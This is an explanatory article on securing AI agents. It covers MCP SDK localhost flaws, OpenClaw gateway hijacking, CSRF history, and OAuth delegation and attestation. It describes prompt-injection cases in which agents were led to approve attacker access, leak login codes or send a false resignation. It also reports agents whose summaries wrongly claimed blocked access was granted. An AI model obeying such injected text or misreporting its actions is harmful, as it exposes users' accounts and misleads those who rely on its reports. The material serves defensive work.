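Many of the MCP servers that give agents their tools run on the user's own computer. An agent can exchange messages with such a server directly or over HTTP, but a browser can reach only the servers that use HTTP. Most developers build their servers with a software development kit (SDK), a library that handles MCP for them, so an unsafe default in the SDK ends up in every server whose developer doesn't change it.

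In December 2025 the maintainers of the TypeScript SDK announced that its protection against DNS rebinding had been off by default. CIRCL's *GHSA-w48q-cv73-mx4w* (2025), a copy of their advisory kept by Luxembourg's computer incident response centre, specifies which servers the new version protects. The Python SDK had the same flaw. OSV's *PYSEC-2026-1617* (2026), an entry in a public database of flaws in open-source software, rates its severity 7.6 out of 10 and says it applies when a server runs on localhost, uses HTTP, requires no authentication, and its developer has not manually turned on the protection.

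Two more SDKs followed in April 2026. The Java SDK did not check the Origin header before version 1.0.0, according to GCVE's vulnerability record *GHSA-8JXR-PR72-R468* (2026). An outsider could therefore call a server's tools "as if they were a locally running MCP connected AI agent". The MCP specification already had a rule that would have prevented this: "Servers MUST validate the Origin header on all incoming connections". The Go SDK had left its protection off by default, as the TypeScript and Python SDKs had, and OSV's *CVE-2026-34742* lists the version that fixed this.

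| SDK | Record | Unsafe default | Fixed in | Repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TypeScript | CVE-2025-66414 | Rebinding protection off | 1.24.0 | Protection on for localhost servers made with the SDK's standard function |
| Python | CVE-2025-66416 | Rebinding protection off | 1.23.0 | Protection on for localhost servers made with FastMCP, the SDK's standard method |
| Java | CVE-2026-35568 | No Origin check | 1.0.0 | Upgrade, or put a proxy that checks Host and Origin in front |
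| Go | CVE-2026-34742 | Rebinding protection off | 1.4.0 | Upgrade to the corrected default |

The same omission in four libraries suggests a shared assumption more than four separate mistakes. The specification included a rule against DNS rebinding, but the libraries' developers still trusted callers on localhost.

Installing the new version does not protect every server. The Python fix works automatically only for servers built in the standard way. Developers who assembled theirs from lower-level parts have to configure the protection themselves, according to GitLab's advisory. The TypeScript fix has a similar exception. For those who cannot upgrade the Java SDK, the software security company Endor Labs lists two alternatives, a proxy in front of the server that strictly checks both headers or a software framework that already does so. Because a server running the current version can still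 be unprotected, an inventory of MCP servers should record how the developer built each one and whether it requires a login, as well as its version.

### OpenClaw's exception for localhost

OpenClaw is an open-source agent that runs on its user's computer and connects to messaging apps, calendars and development tools. Its central program, the gateway, listens on the loopback address by default. Unlike the MCP servers above, the gateway had a login, but Oasis Security's *OpenClaw Vulnerability* (February 2026) reported that a website could still take control of the agent.

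The gateway relaxed several protections for callers on the same computer. It limited how often a remote caller could guess the password, but did not count or record wrong guesses from localhost. New devices normally needed the user's approval, but the gateway automatically approved those on localhost. It also failed to check the origin of some connections. These exceptions suited OpenClaw's own apps, which all connect from localhost, but a web page open in the user's browser connects from localhost too. The page did not need DNS rebinding to reach the gateway, because browsers let a page from any site open a WebSocket, a lasting two-way connection, to a local program.

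Oasis, which sells a product for managing agents' access, calls the agent "trivially vulnerable" to hijacking from any website. The maintainers' advisory, reproduced in Miggo's *GHSA-jmmg-jqc7-5qf4*, instead describes the flaw as serious but conditional. The attack worked only if the user had chosen password login and opened a malicious page, and the attacker guessed the password. OpenClaw also offered login with a random token too long to guess realistically. The severity scores partly reflect this disagreement. OSV's *GHSA-jmmg-jqc7-5qf4* (2026) lists 7.5 (high) under one version of the standard scoring system and 5.7 (medium) under the next.

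Still, people choose weak passwords, and the limit on guesses exists to protect them. The maintainers released a fix, version 2026.2.25, within a day of the report. It tightened checks on WebSocket connections and reduced trust in localhost, according to Techzine's *Flaw in OpenClaw allows complete takeover of AI agent*.

OpenClaw had similar flaws before and after this one. Weeks earlier, the maintainers had fixed one that let a malicious page obtain the gateway's access token. The University of Toronto's *OpenClaw vulnerability notification* warned staff that listening only on loopback gave no protection, because the user's own browser made the connection. In March 2026 the maintainers disclosed that a page could get around the origin check when the gateway relied on a separate proxy to handle logins, a flaw recorded in OSV's *GHSA-5wcw-8jjv-m286* (2026). According to the security tracker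 of NixOS, a Linux distribution, version 2026.2.25 itself had a gap in its limits on login attempts from programs other than browsers, and the gap lasted until version 2026.5.26. The stated risk was mainly that someone could overload the gateway.

Each fix closed one route into a program whose designers originally assumed that local callers were safe. Anyone checking such a program should therefore test the login method and network setup actually in use, and test again after each update.

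### When the caller is the agent

In all of these cases an outsider reaches the agent's tools through a browser. The agent may also connect to an internal service itself while following text that an outsider wrote. Suppose a supplier's invoice includes an instruction to open the internal staff directory and put the finance team's phone numbers in the reply. If the clerk's agent complies, it requests the directory by its correct name, so the Host header is right. No outside page caused the request, so there is no foreign origin to reject. The DNS filter has nothing to block, and if the agent connects without a browser, no permission prompt appears. All the repairs so far are designed to catch a browser mixing up two sites, which doesn't happen here.

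GitLab's *GHSA-grc3-2j34-p6gm* (2026) describes a flaw, disclosed in July 2026, in an OpenClaw feature that forwarded certain actions to a gateway. The language model could supply the gateway's address, and if it chose a loopback address, OpenClaw sent the gateway's credentials there along with the action, even though a different program might have been listening. The advisory does not mention prompt injection, but a model that reads untrusted text may take an address from it. The general repair is for ordinary code to tie each credential to a fixed destination, so that the model's output cannot change where the credential is sent.

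The main protection against this second failure is to limit where the agent can connect. The limit has to be enforced outside the model, by a firewall or proxy that all the agent's traffic must pass through, because a model that has accepted a hostile instruction may also ignore an instruction to stay away from the directory. The inventory already lists the destinations. The clerk's agent needs only the mail and accounting systems, so the firewall or proxy can block everything else without affecting the task.

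A list of permitted names has the weakness that Dean and colleagues found in Java, because the owner of a name controls which address it points to. If the agent may visit any outside website, the proxy has to look up the site's numeric address, refuse it if it is internal, and otherwise connect to that same address without a second lookup. Loopback is harder to close because traffic from the laptop to itself never passes through the company's firewall, and an agent on the clerk's laptop shares the loopback address with every other program there. The simplest remedy is usually to run the agent in a virtual machine, a simulated computer with its own loopback address, and give it no route to the laptop's services.

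Even then, a permitted service may pass requests on to a forbidden one. Goel's agent reached production through a software pipeline it was allowed to start, and an MCP server on the permitted list could similarly pass the clerk's agent's requests to a forbidden service. The check has to cover everything each permitted service can contact.

### Going through the clerk's laptop

The checks are fairly quick. For each service, someone finds out which addresses it listens on and narrows them if possible, so that a tool for one laptop is not open to the whole office. They connect from the laptop without credentials and see what the service returns. They repeat the request with a wrong Host header, then with a foreign Origin, and the service should refuse both requests. If the service has a login, they confirm that wrong passwords from localhost count towards the limit on failed logins and that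 new devices need approval.

An illustrative result for the clerk's laptop might look like this.

| Service | Requires a login | Refuses a wrong Host or Origin | Agent needs it | Action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mail system | Yes | Yes | Yes | Allow |
| Accounting system | Yes | Yes | Yes | Allow |
| MCP server for purchase orders, on loopback | No | No | Yes | Update the SDK, add a login, move it next to the agent |
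| Staff directory | No | No | No | Add a login and header checks, close it to the agent |
| Office printer | No | No | No | Filter inside addresses from DNS answers, close it to the agent |
| Design program's local helper, on loopback | No | Unknown | No | Keep the agent in its own virtual machine |

The staff directory has to be closed to the agent, and it also needs header checks to guard against a malicious page in the clerk's own browser. Neither repair covers the other threat. A login helps with both threats, provided that the agent has no credentials for the directory and the clerk's browser is not already signed in.

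If time is short, the MCP server should come first. It is the only service in the table that the agent has to use and that anyone on the laptop can use without proving who they are. Adding a login may annoy the developer who set it up, but a program can send a long random token with every connection, so nobody has to type it.

The mail and accounting systems pass every check in the table. They ignore the caller's location and require a login, but the agent is still using the clerk's login from that morning.

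## Checking services that trust a logged-in session

Each web request arrives separately, so after the clerk's morning login the accounting system needs a way to recognise the clerk's later requests. Most websites use a cookie, a short piece of text that a site gives to a browser. At login, the site creates a long random number for the session, records whose session it is, and puts the number in a cookie. The browser attaches the cookie to every later request to that site. The site looks up the number and treats the request as the clerk's.

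A session cookie shows that a request came from a certain user's browser but not that the user asked for it, as Zeller and Felten (2008) point out in *Cross-Site Request Forgeries*. The same is true of a saved password or a certificate that the browser sends automatically. A site could confirm the user's intention by making people retype their password for every request, but Zeller and Felten thought this would make sites too awkward to use. Services therefore infer the intention from the session. That inference failed on the web long before agents existed, and web developers' fixes do little to restrain an agent.

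### How other sites forged requests

In June 2001 a member of Bugtraq, a mailing list about security flaws, warned that a post on a discussion forum could make its readers' browsers publish messages there in the readers' names. Two days later Peter W (2001) replied in *Cross-Site Request Forgeries* that a web page or an email could make a browser send a request to any site where its user had an open session, and even to servers behind a company firewall. Peter W named the problem and wrote that many web applications were good at identifying users but "terrible at verifying origins and intent". They checked whether a request carried a login and had complete fields, and Peter W wanted them also to check whether the user had filled in the site's own form. The receiving site had to do this because nobody could filter every page and email that might start such a request.

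*Lightweight Server Support for Browser-Based CSRF Protection*, by Czeskis, Moshchuk and colleagues, later described the browser in these attacks as a confused deputy. The browser is also a confused deputy in DNS rebinding.

Seven years after Peter W's post, Zeller and Felten looked at about ten popular websites and found serious flaws of this kind on four. An outsider could get a reader's email address from the New York Times' site. At ING Direct, then one of the largest savings banks in the United States, an outsider could open an account in a customer's name and transfer the customer's money out. Encryption didn't prevent this, because the request travelled over the customer's own encrypted connection. The same-origin policy didn't prevent it either, because it lets a page send requests to other sites and withholds only the replies, which a thief didn't need to read. Zeller and Felten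 told the New York Times about its flaw in September 2007, and the newspaper took about a year to fix it.

### What the repairs prove

Later repairs check where a request came from. The most popular in 2008 was a secret token, a random value that a site puts in each form it serves and requires with the submission. Another site's page cannot read the form, so it cannot copy the value. In *Robust Defenses for Cross-Site Request Forgery*, Barth, Jackson and Mitchell (2008) found that developers often implemented these tokens incorrectly. One protection tool, NoForge, added the secret to every link on a page, including links to other sites, which revealed it to those sites.

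A site can instead check the Referer header, which gives the address of the page that started the request, but some legitimate requests arrive without it. To find out how many, Barth and colleagues spent $200 on advertisements that made each viewer's browser send requests to their servers, and collected 283,945 views in April 2008. Roughly 3% to 11% of users sent no usable header on unencrypted connections, compared with 0.05% to 0.22% on encrypted ones. The team concluded that network equipment was removing the header for privacy, since a full address can reveal what someone searched for. They also concluded that this equipment could not alter encrypted traffic. A site that used encryption could therefore reject requests without the header and block few legitimate users.

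Barth and colleagues also proposed the Origin header, which browsers later adopted. It leaves out the page's full address, so administrators have less reason to remove it.

Browser makers later added a cookie setting called SameSite. When a site applies it to its session cookie, the browser leaves the cookie out of requests that start on other sites. The strict form has no exceptions, while the lax form lets the browser send the cookie when the user follows an ordinary link. Since 2020, Chrome has applied the lax form by default. A forged payment request now usually arrives without a session, so the bank treats it as coming from someone who isn't logged in. Current browsers also send headers known as Fetch Metadata, which show whether a request began on the same site, on another site or directly with the user, for instance when someone types an address.

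Each of these defences gives evidence that a request came from the site's own pages. A correct token shows that the sender had loaded the site's form, the Origin and Referer headers show which site's page started the request, and a strict SameSite cookie shows that no other site started it. None of them shows that a person pressed the button. In 2008 it was reasonable to assume that a person had, because little else operated a site's pages. Malicious software on the user's computer could, but Barth and colleagues excluded it from their study because it can replace the browser and defeat any defence inside it. An agent isn't malicious software, but it too can operate the site's own pages, so its requests pass these checks.

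### The agent uses the real form

When the clerk's agent queues a payment, it opens the accounting system's payment page, fills in the form and presses the button. The form contains the right secret, the Origin header names the accounting system, and the browser includes the cookie because no other site started the request. Every check correctly passes, since nobody has forged the request. The checks pass whether the agent is paying an invoice that the clerk wanted paid or following an instruction that a supplier hid in an attachment.

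Hossen (2026), in *The Agent Clicks Approve*, tested this with agents built on Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.5. In one task, the user asked only for a summary of a page about exporting billing data. A two-sentence note on the page led the agent to a different site, where it approved an outside application's request for access to the user's account. In another task, the user asked the agent to complete any pending setup steps. A similar note led it to register an attacker's web address, to which the service would send the account's billing events from then on. Without a defence, the agents took the unwanted action in all 73 runs. They took it in none of the 92 runs in which Hossen replaced the notes with harmless text.

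The rate would be lower in many other settings. Hossen used one direct, clearly visible note for each task, and the test service did not require a new login or a second confirmation. On another version of the pages, a vaguer note in small print worked on Claude Haiku 4.5 in four of ten runs and on GPT-5.4, an earlier OpenAI model, in none. But the first task involved a consent screen, which exists to get the account holder's click, and the service had no way to check who clicked.

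The comparison with CSRF holds for the session and breaks down for most of what happens around it.

| | CSRF | Agent in the user's browser |
|---|---|---|
| Source of authority | The user's open session | The user's open session |
| Who may choose the action | The author of an outside page | The author of any text the agent reads, even on the site itself |
| Where the request starts | On another site | On the site's own page |
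| Reading the site's reply | Normally impossible | Part of the agent's work |
| Several steps across sites | Only steps the attacker prepared in advance | The agent adapts each step to what it finds |
| Reliability for the attacker | High if the site has no defence | Varies with the model and the wording |
| Effect of tokens, Origin and SameSite | They stop the request | The request passes |

The defender has the advantage in the reliability row because a browser sends whatever request a page specifies, while an agent may notice that something is wrong. In one of Hossen's variations, the user authorized access to one account and the page requested access to another. GPT-5.5 declined in all eight runs, but Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted the wrong approval in all five runs.

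Agents also make hijacked requests harder to filter out. A bank can reject every payment request that starts on another site, because hardly any honest customer pays that way. It has no equally simple rule for an agent, whose legitimate and hijacked requests both come from the bank's own page.

### Reading one site and writing to another

A forged request could change something on a site, but the same-origin policy stopped the attacker from reading the reply. An agent has to read the reply to do its job. What it reads stays in its working history, which the browser does not separate by site, so the agent carries it to the next site it visits.

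In August 2025, *Agentic Browser Security*, by Chaikin and Sahib, described a flaw in Comet, a browser from the AI company Perplexity. Both work for Brave, which makes a rival browser with its own AI assistant. A stranger's comment on a public page could take over Comet's agent when the user asked for a summary of that page. In Brave's demonstration, the agent read a login code in the user's mailbox and passed it to the stranger, who could then take over the user's Perplexity account. Chaikin and Sahib call the same-origin policy "effectively useless" here, because the agent acts with the user's full privileges on every site where the user is logged in.

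Brave reported the flaw on 25 July 2025. Perplexity released a first fix two days later, but Brave found it incomplete the next day. Tests on 13 August suggested that a further fix had worked, and Brave published its account a week later. It then added that Perplexity still had not fully prevented this kind of attack. Both the quick response and the repeated repairs are typical of a flaw that can't be fixed by correcting a single line of code.

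Other browsers had the same weakness to different degrees. In *Agentic Browsers and the Same-Origin Policy*, Roesner and Kohlbrenner (2026) tested seven browsers with AI features early in 2026. They completed a cross-site data theft on OpenAI's ChatGPT Atlas, and found that such a theft would be possible in Chrome with Gemini, Claude for Chrome and Comet if a prompt injection succeeded. They conclude that the same-origin policy in these products is only as strong as the agent's resistance to prompt injection. Brave's assistant and Microsoft's Edge were safer, mainly because their agents could do less. Google, Microsoft and Brave engaged with the findings. OpenAI declined the report because it lacked a complete prompt injection attack, and Anthropic had not replied by publication.

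Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Same-Origin Policy for Agentic Browsers*, measured how often agents carry private data from one page to another. In their tests, an agent handled private information on one page, such as a bank or insurance account, and then visited a second page containing hostile text. The result depended heavily on how much of the second page the attacker controlled. Atlas copied the private data to the second page in 29 of 30 runs on imitation Google Forms, where the attacker wrote the entire page, and in 12 of 30 on imitation GitHub pages, where the attacker could only post content.

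Data also crossed between sites without any attacker. Wang and colleagues placed one site's page in a frame inside another's, as many websites do with maps and advertisements, and asked an open-source browser's agent to type a summary of what it saw into a text box on the outer page. Every time, the agent copied the framed data into the box, although a script on the outer page could not have read that data from the frame. The team saw no such leaks when the agent browsed between separate pages with no hostile text.

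The problem persisted through mid-2026. At the end of June, Horne (2026) reported in *AI browsers were tricked into revealing passwords with a shockingly simple approach* that the security firm LayerX had gotten all six AI browsing tools it tested to reveal sensitive data, and that most of the vendors had not fixed the flaw.

### Limits in the browser

Google's design for Chrome is meant to restore some of the separation between sites. Parker (2025), in *Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome*, describes two lists for each task, one of sites the agent may only read and one of sites where it may also click and type. A component that never sees untrusted web content assigns sites to these lists. For the clerk's task, the mail system could go on the first list and the accounting system on the second. The agent would then be unable to send email or visit the personnel system,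 even if an invoice contained instructions to do so. Chrome's initial version kept only the second list, which would let the agent both read and act in the mail system.

Limits of this kind cannot stop hostile text on a permitted site from causing the agent to misuse that site. *Prismata* (2026) gives the example of an online shop where an attacker planted instructions in a product review. One click on the shop's pages might complete the user's purchase, and another might reply to the attacker. A rule that allows the agent to click on the site allows both. The clerk's agent needs to read invoices and queue payments, so even with both lists in force, a false invoice could still lead to a payment. Chrome therefore adds a second model that checks each proposed action against the user's goal. This model receives only a description of the action, not the page, so text on the page cannot influence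 it directly.

Wang and colleagues' own repair instead labels everything the agent reads with the site it came from, and keeps the label when the agent rewrites the text. When the agent is about to enter the data on a different site, the software stops it until the user agrees. In their tests this eliminated the violations and added 2% to 6% to the running time. The clerk would find the approval requests tiresome, because matching invoices with purchase orders means repeatedly moving data from the mail system to the accounting system.

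A simpler approach is to give the agent fewer sessions. When OpenAI launched Atlas in October 2025, it included a logged-out mode in which the agent can't access the user's accounts, according to Fortune (2025). This mode works well for research on public websites, but the agent can't use it to pay invoices. The nearest equivalent for the clerk is a separate browser profile with its own cookies. If someone signs in to only the mail and accounting systems in that profile, the agent can't reach the other five of the seven systems in the inventory. The profile should also have no unnecessary extensions. The Hacker News' *One Extension Could Hijack AI Assistants Across Chrome, Comet, Edge, Opera Neon* (2026) reports that researchers used a single extension to take over the AI features of five browser products.

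The remaining defence is to ask the user. Chrome's agent needs confirmation before it opens certain banking or medical sites and before it signs in with a saved password. Parker writes only that it "will try to" pause before a purchase, a payment or a message. Atlas has a Watch Mode meant to keep the user attentive while the agent works on sensitive sites. Both safeguards assume someone is at the computer. If the clerk is at lunch, the agent has to wait, and a clerk who returns to forty requests may approve them without reading them.

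OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes a test in which the user wanted an out-of-office reply, but the agent read a hostile email and sent the user's resignation to the chief executive. OpenAI trained a new version of the agent against such attacks, but it considers prompt injection unlikely ever to be fully solved. It advises users to keep the agent logged out where possible and otherwise limit it to specific sites, to give it narrow tasks, and to read each confirmation request carefully.

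### Which actions need more than a session

The owner of the accounting system cannot rely on every user to follow that advice, but can decide what the system will do with no more proof than a logged-in session. The first step is to list everything it does on that basis now.

For each action, the owner should ask what would follow if the account holder had not chosen it. The owner should consider whether someone could undo the action, whether it moves money or sends something out in the account holder's name, and whether it lets somebody else in. Hossen's two tasks both ended with an outsider gaining access that remains after the agent stops or the user logs out. By these tests, the clerk's agent can read purchase orders with only a session. Adding a supplier, changing a supplier's bank details or setting a forwarding rule in the mail system should require fresh proof that the clerk wants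 it. A single request to set a forwarding rule could send an outsider a copy of every later message.

The agent may be able to supply that proof itself. A password prompt adds little protection if the browser fills in the password. A code sent by email is no better if the agent reads the mailbox, as the Comet demonstration showed. The proof has to come from something the agent cannot operate, such as the clerk's phone, and it has to cover the details of the transaction. The phone should display the supplier, the account number and the amount as the accounting system received them, because a clerk who sees only a request to approve a login cannot spot a changed account number.

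Those details should not come from the agent's report. Hossen also ran the consent task with a defence that blocked the approval. In 49 of 53 of these runs, the agent advised the user in its final summary to approve the access themselves, and in two others it wrongly stated that the access had been approved. A user who trusted the summary might then grant the access that the defence had blocked.

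Requiring fresh proof for every payment would bring back the constant retyping that Zeller and Felten ruled out. For routine actions, the service can instead compare each request with a record of what the user authorized before the agent read anything. Hossen built this check into the test service. The notes still misled the agents into sending requests in all 70 runs, but the service rejected every one. It allowed the authorized action in all 73 runs where the user had named it. Telling the model the same rule was much less effective, since seven of ten attacks on Claude Haiku 4.5 still succeeded.

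The perfect score depends on a correct record, and Hossen's software could derive one only from requests in two fixed forms. The clerk's instruction to match the week's invoices doesn't specify a supplier or an amount, so a strict check would reject every payment. The approved purchase orders could supply both details, provided that the agent cannot edit them, because they already state whom the company agreed to pay and how much.

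Hossen's check also requires the service to identify when an agent is operating a session. The accounting system cannot do this, because the clerk and the agent send it the same cookie.

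## Giving the agent its own identity and limited authority

The accounting system could distinguish the agent from the clerk if the agent signed in as itself. At present, the agent impersonates the clerk by acting under the clerk's identity. The alternative is delegation, in which the agent acts under its own identity with authority the clerk has granted it.

Impersonation is common because it is easy. A developer only has to pass the user's token to the agent, as Red Hat, which makes software for company servers, explains in a post on agent security. NIST's *Back to the Future*, a post by Bill Fisher and Ryan Galluzzo of the US standards agency, calls credential sharing "a bad idea in all contexts". Their main objection is that it weakens accountability. An organisation that handles payments or health records may have to prove who carried out a transaction, which is hard when two parties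 use one login. They raise the same objection to running an agent on a laptop under its user's account, which many developers like to do. They also accept that people will keep sharing their logins unless the secure method is easy to use.

| | Impersonation | Delegation |
|---|---|---|
| What the accounting system receives | The clerk's session | The agent's identity, the clerk's identity and the rights granted |
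| What the log records | The clerk queued a payment | The agent queued a payment for the clerk |
| What an administrator can revoke | The clerk's session or password, which locks out the clerk too | The agent's access alone |
| What a thief obtains | Everything the session allows | What the agent's token allows, until it expires |

The better log records that the agent queued a payment on the clerk's behalf, but not whether the clerk wanted that payment, so the company still has to decide who is responsible for a mistake.

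### From the clerk's approval to a token

OAuth 2.0 is a widely used standard that lets people give a program limited access to an account without sharing their password. The program, called the client, gets a token and presents it to the service. According to the Agentic AI Foundation, which hosts MCP, an authorization server issues the token, and the service checks it and applies its own rules.

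*AI Agent Authentication and Authorization* (Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues, 2026) applies OAuth to agents. It is a draft for the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which publishes many of the internet's technical standards, and its six authors work for companies including AWS, OpenAI and Okta. For the clerk, the procedure would go as follows.

1. The agent starts and receives a short-lived credential of its own from the company's identity system.
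2. The agent sends the clerk's browser to the authorization server. The clerk signs in there, reads what access the agent is requesting, and approves it. The agent never handles the clerk's password.
3. The authorization server returns a code through the browser. The agent trades the code for an access token, and uses its own credential to prove that it is the program the clerk approved.
4. The agent presents the token to the accounting system. The token contains the clerk's identity, the agent's identity, the one service that should accept it, the rights granted and an expiry time.

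The clerk's approval is the weak point in this procedure, because an agent that operates the clerk's browser could approve its own request. Hossen's agents approved an outside application's access on the same kind of consent screen. The clerk should therefore approve from a phone or from a browser profile that the agent cannot use. Kasselman and colleagues add that a click in the agent's own window does not count as authorization until the authorization server has confirmed it, for instance through a notification on the user's phone.

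The agent often reaches a service through another program. Suppose it reads purchase orders through a Model Context Protocol (MCP) server, which fetches them from a database. MCP's security guidance (2026) forbids the server from forwarding the agent's token to the database. If several services accept the same token, someone who steals it from one can use it at the others.

Token exchange, defined in the IETF standard RFC 8693, avoids the problem. The MCP server gives the token it received to the authorization server and gets back a new one that only the database accepts. The new token can include an actor claim, a field that records who is acting for whom. If the work passes through more programs, each exchange places the earlier claim inside a new one, so an investigator can read the whole chain from the last token.

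Products fill in these fields differently. Kasselman and colleagues put the user in the token's subject field, while Red Hat's example puts the agent there and the user in the actor claim. Both layouts record the same facts, but a service built for one that receives the other could mistake the agent for the clerk. Anyone connecting products from several vendors should check which layout each one uses before relying on the logs.

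A short lifetime matters because some services check a token without contacting the authorization server, so they would keep accepting it until it expires, even after an administrator had withdrawn the agent's access. Kasselman and colleagues recommend that services subscribe to notices of revoked access and act on them promptly. If a notice doesn't arrive, a token with a ten-minute lifetime still expires within ten minutes. Most tokens also work for anyone who holds them, so Fisher and Galluzzo recommend Demonstrating Proof of Possession (DPoP), which requires the sender to prove that it holds a secret key tied to the token.

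### The overlap of three sets of rights

A delegated agent should be able to do only what the user may do, what the agent may do and what the task requires. Written with the symbol for the overlap of sets, the rule is:

effective rights = user's rights ∩ agent's rights ∩ task's scope

Red Hat demonstrated the first two terms with five documents and a policy engine that works out the overlap. A user named Bob has rights to Finance and Admin documents. He asks an agent called summarizer-tech, which has rights to Finance and Engineering documents, for help.

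| Document | Right required | Bob alone | Bob through the agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engineering Roadmap | Engineering | No | No |
| Q4 Financial Report | Finance | Yes | Yes |
| Admin Policies | Admin | Yes | No |
| HR Guidelines | HR | No | No |
| All-Hands Summary | None | Yes | Yes |
| Total | | 3 | 2 |

Bob can reach two documents instead of three because the agent has no Admin rights. Just as importantly, he can't use the agent to read the Engineering Roadmap, even though the agent itself may read it. Hardy's compiler lacked this protection.

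Longer chains narrow access further. Another user, Alice, and the agent summarizer-tech both have Engineering and Finance rights. If summarizer-tech passes some of her work to an agent with Engineering and Admin rights, the second agent can use only Engineering rights for that work. The policy engine does this calculation outside the agents, which have no information about permissions, so text that misleads an agent can't change the result.

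Also limiting access to what the task needs would reduce Bob's access further. If he wanted only a summary of the financial report, his access would fall from two documents to one. In the illustrative inventory, the clerk has 23 rights and the agent needs three of them. To match invoices without paying them, the agent would need only two.

The task's scope is also the hardest of the three to establish. The company directory already lists the user's rights, and an administrator can write down the agent's, but the task is given as a sentence in ordinary English. Kasselman and colleagues expect the agent to work out in a planning step which rights it needs, but their draft does not cover how.

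The Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026) partly limits an agent's authority. A server can specify which rights a request needs, and the client should ask for only those. If the server specifies none, the client asks for every right on the server's published list, which is supposed to be minimal. When a later request needs another right, the client asks for a new token that combines the old rights with the new one. This saves the user from approving the same right twice, but the token can only gain rights as the task goes on. Least privilege would require the agent to give up each right once it had finished with it.

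Companies can also set up MCP access centrally. *Enterprise-Managed Authorization* (Carleton, 2026) announced in June that an extension for this was stable. With it, employees can reach all their connected MCP servers through one login instead of a series of consent prompts. In the first implementation, described in Anthropic's *Centrally manage authorization for MCP connectors*, employees inherit access through their existing groups and roles. This is convenient, but roles are a poor substitute for the task's scope, since much of the surplus that Noyan measured lay within the role itself.

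The formula also works only when there is a user. Red Hat's policy engine refuses any agent request without one. Kasselman and colleagues let an agent obtain a token for itself, which a company would need for a job that runs overnight. The formula then contains only the agent's rights, and anyone who can influence the agent can use all of them. An overnight job should therefore have a separate identity with very few rights.

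Even with all three terms in place, the rule does not cover a supplier who hides an instruction in an invoice. The token still identifies the clerk as the user, so the policy engine applies the clerk's rights. It cannot detect that the request came from the supplier.

### Evidence of which program is running

All of this depends on the agent's own credential. The quick way to provide one is an API key, a long random string that a developer pastes into a settings file. Anyone who finds the key can use it, and the service can't tell who did. Fisher and Galluzzo add that these keys tend to give broad access and are often left readable in settings files and logs. Kasselman and colleagues call static API keys an "antipattern for agent identity".

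They recommend workload identity instead, a credential issued to a running program based on evidence of what it is and where it runs. The best-known framework is SPIFFE (Secure Production Identity Framework for Everyone). When the agent starts, a separate component collects evidence about it in a step called attestation, such as which platform launched it, which machine it is on and whether its software matches an approved version. If the evidence satisfies the company's policy, the component issues a short-lived credential, and it repeats the process before the credential expires. Nobody has to paste or store a key. An abandoned pilot would also lose its access once someone shut the agent down, because a stopped program cannot renew its credential.

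Many agents still have no such credential. The figures from Aembit's survey and from Arkose Labs suggested this, and the Model Context Protocol's November 2026 roadmap says that existing servers "lean on pasted API keys and long-lived refresh tokens".

Attestation gives a service good grounds to believe that a known program is making the request. The service can't infer from this how an agent will behave, as services used to do with other programs, because text the agent reads can change its behavior. For example, a company's agent might pass attestation and then read a supplier's invoice with a hidden instruction in it. The agent's software is unchanged and its credential is still valid, but it may now be following the supplier's instruction.

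*Attestation is All You Need* (Li, Niu and colleagues, 2026) studies this problem on the shared computing clusters that scientists use for large calculations. When a researcher starts an agent there, it inherits the researcher's login and file permissions, often across several projects. If text planted in shared data takes over the agent, it still passes every identity and permission check. The paper concludes that an agent's identity is "not a sufficient security primitive" for such work.

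Their system, AEGIS, therefore attests to each agent's behaviour. Each agent starts with a profile listing the files, network destinations, tools and amounts of data that its job requires. Software on each machine records what the agent does and sends a signed report every second to a central verifier, which can slow the job down, cut off its access to files or terminate it.

The team staged four kinds of attack, three times each, on a single large server. AEGIS detected all of them, typically half a second after they began. In a separate simulation, none of four simpler defences caught more than two of the four attacks. AEGIS raised no alarms during 42 harmless actions.

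These are good results for the mechanism, but the same team wrote the attacks and the rules. Detection depended heavily on the rules, and AEGIS caught none of the four attacks when the profile covered only file paths. It also detects violations only after they happen. By then, the agents had sent out between 50 and 519 bytes, and even 50 bytes is more than enough for a password.

The clerk's agent would be harder to monitor this way. A payment to the wrong supplier uses a permitted tool, goes to a permitted destination and involves very little data, so a profile of that kind would let it through. To catch it, a rule would have to compare the payment with what the company owes.

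### Keeping secrets away from the model

Kasselman and colleagues rule out giving the language model access to any credential, because injected text could cause the model to reveal or misuse it. *Agyn* (Benkovich and Valkov, 2026) describes an open-source platform that follows this rule. The platform runs the agent in one container, an isolated environment with its own files and processes, and each MCP server in another. It gives a service's password only to the container that needs it, usually the MCP server's. When the agent requests a purchase order, the MCP server logs in to the database and returns the order, so the agent never holds the password.

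Agyn also issues each agent a certificate when the agent starts and deletes the agent's network identity when it stops, which by default happens after five idle minutes. Network rules block every connection that an administrator has not explicitly allowed.

Benkovich and Valkov compare Agyn's features with those of four other platforms but report no security tests. Because the containers in their design share a loopback address, an MCP server that trusts every caller on localhost would still accept requests from any neighbouring container. The agent can also misuse a password it can't read. If the MCP server can queue payments, an agent under a supplier's influence can ask it to queue the wrong one, and the server will log in with the password and queue it.

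Running MCP servers as local programs that exchange messages directly with the agent is simpler but needs more care. These servers normally take their credentials from the environment, the settings a program receives from the operating system when it starts. Goel's agent readily found secrets there, so the servers should run under a separate account or in a container whose settings the agent cannot read.

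Fisher and Galluzzo warn that even an agent with strictly limited authority may find orphaned credentials, which still work although nobody manages them, and use them to gain more access. A new identity with three rights is little protection if an old administrator's key is still in a folder on the laptop. Before the agent starts, someone should search the machine for such keys and revoke them as well as deleting the files, since other copies may exist.

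### Existing standards as the foundation

NIST's project on agent identity is at an early stage. In February 2026, its National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence (NCCoE) published a concept paper, Booth, Fisher and colleagues' *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*. It proposes to demonstrate how companies can apply existing standards such as OAuth and SPIFFE to their own agents, and leaves agents from untrusted outside sources for later. Much of the paper consists of questions, including how to establish least privilege for an agent when nobody can fully predict what it will need to do, which is the same difficulty as defining the task's scope.

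The paper received more than 600 formal responses, according to the description of a 10 November conference talk, *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026). The project's web page, NCCoE's *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*, now uses "SI", for superintelligence, where the paper used "AI". The centre has published a summary of the responses there and accepts further comments on a rolling basis. It intends to publish a practice guide with example systems built from commercial products, but the project was still in planning in November.

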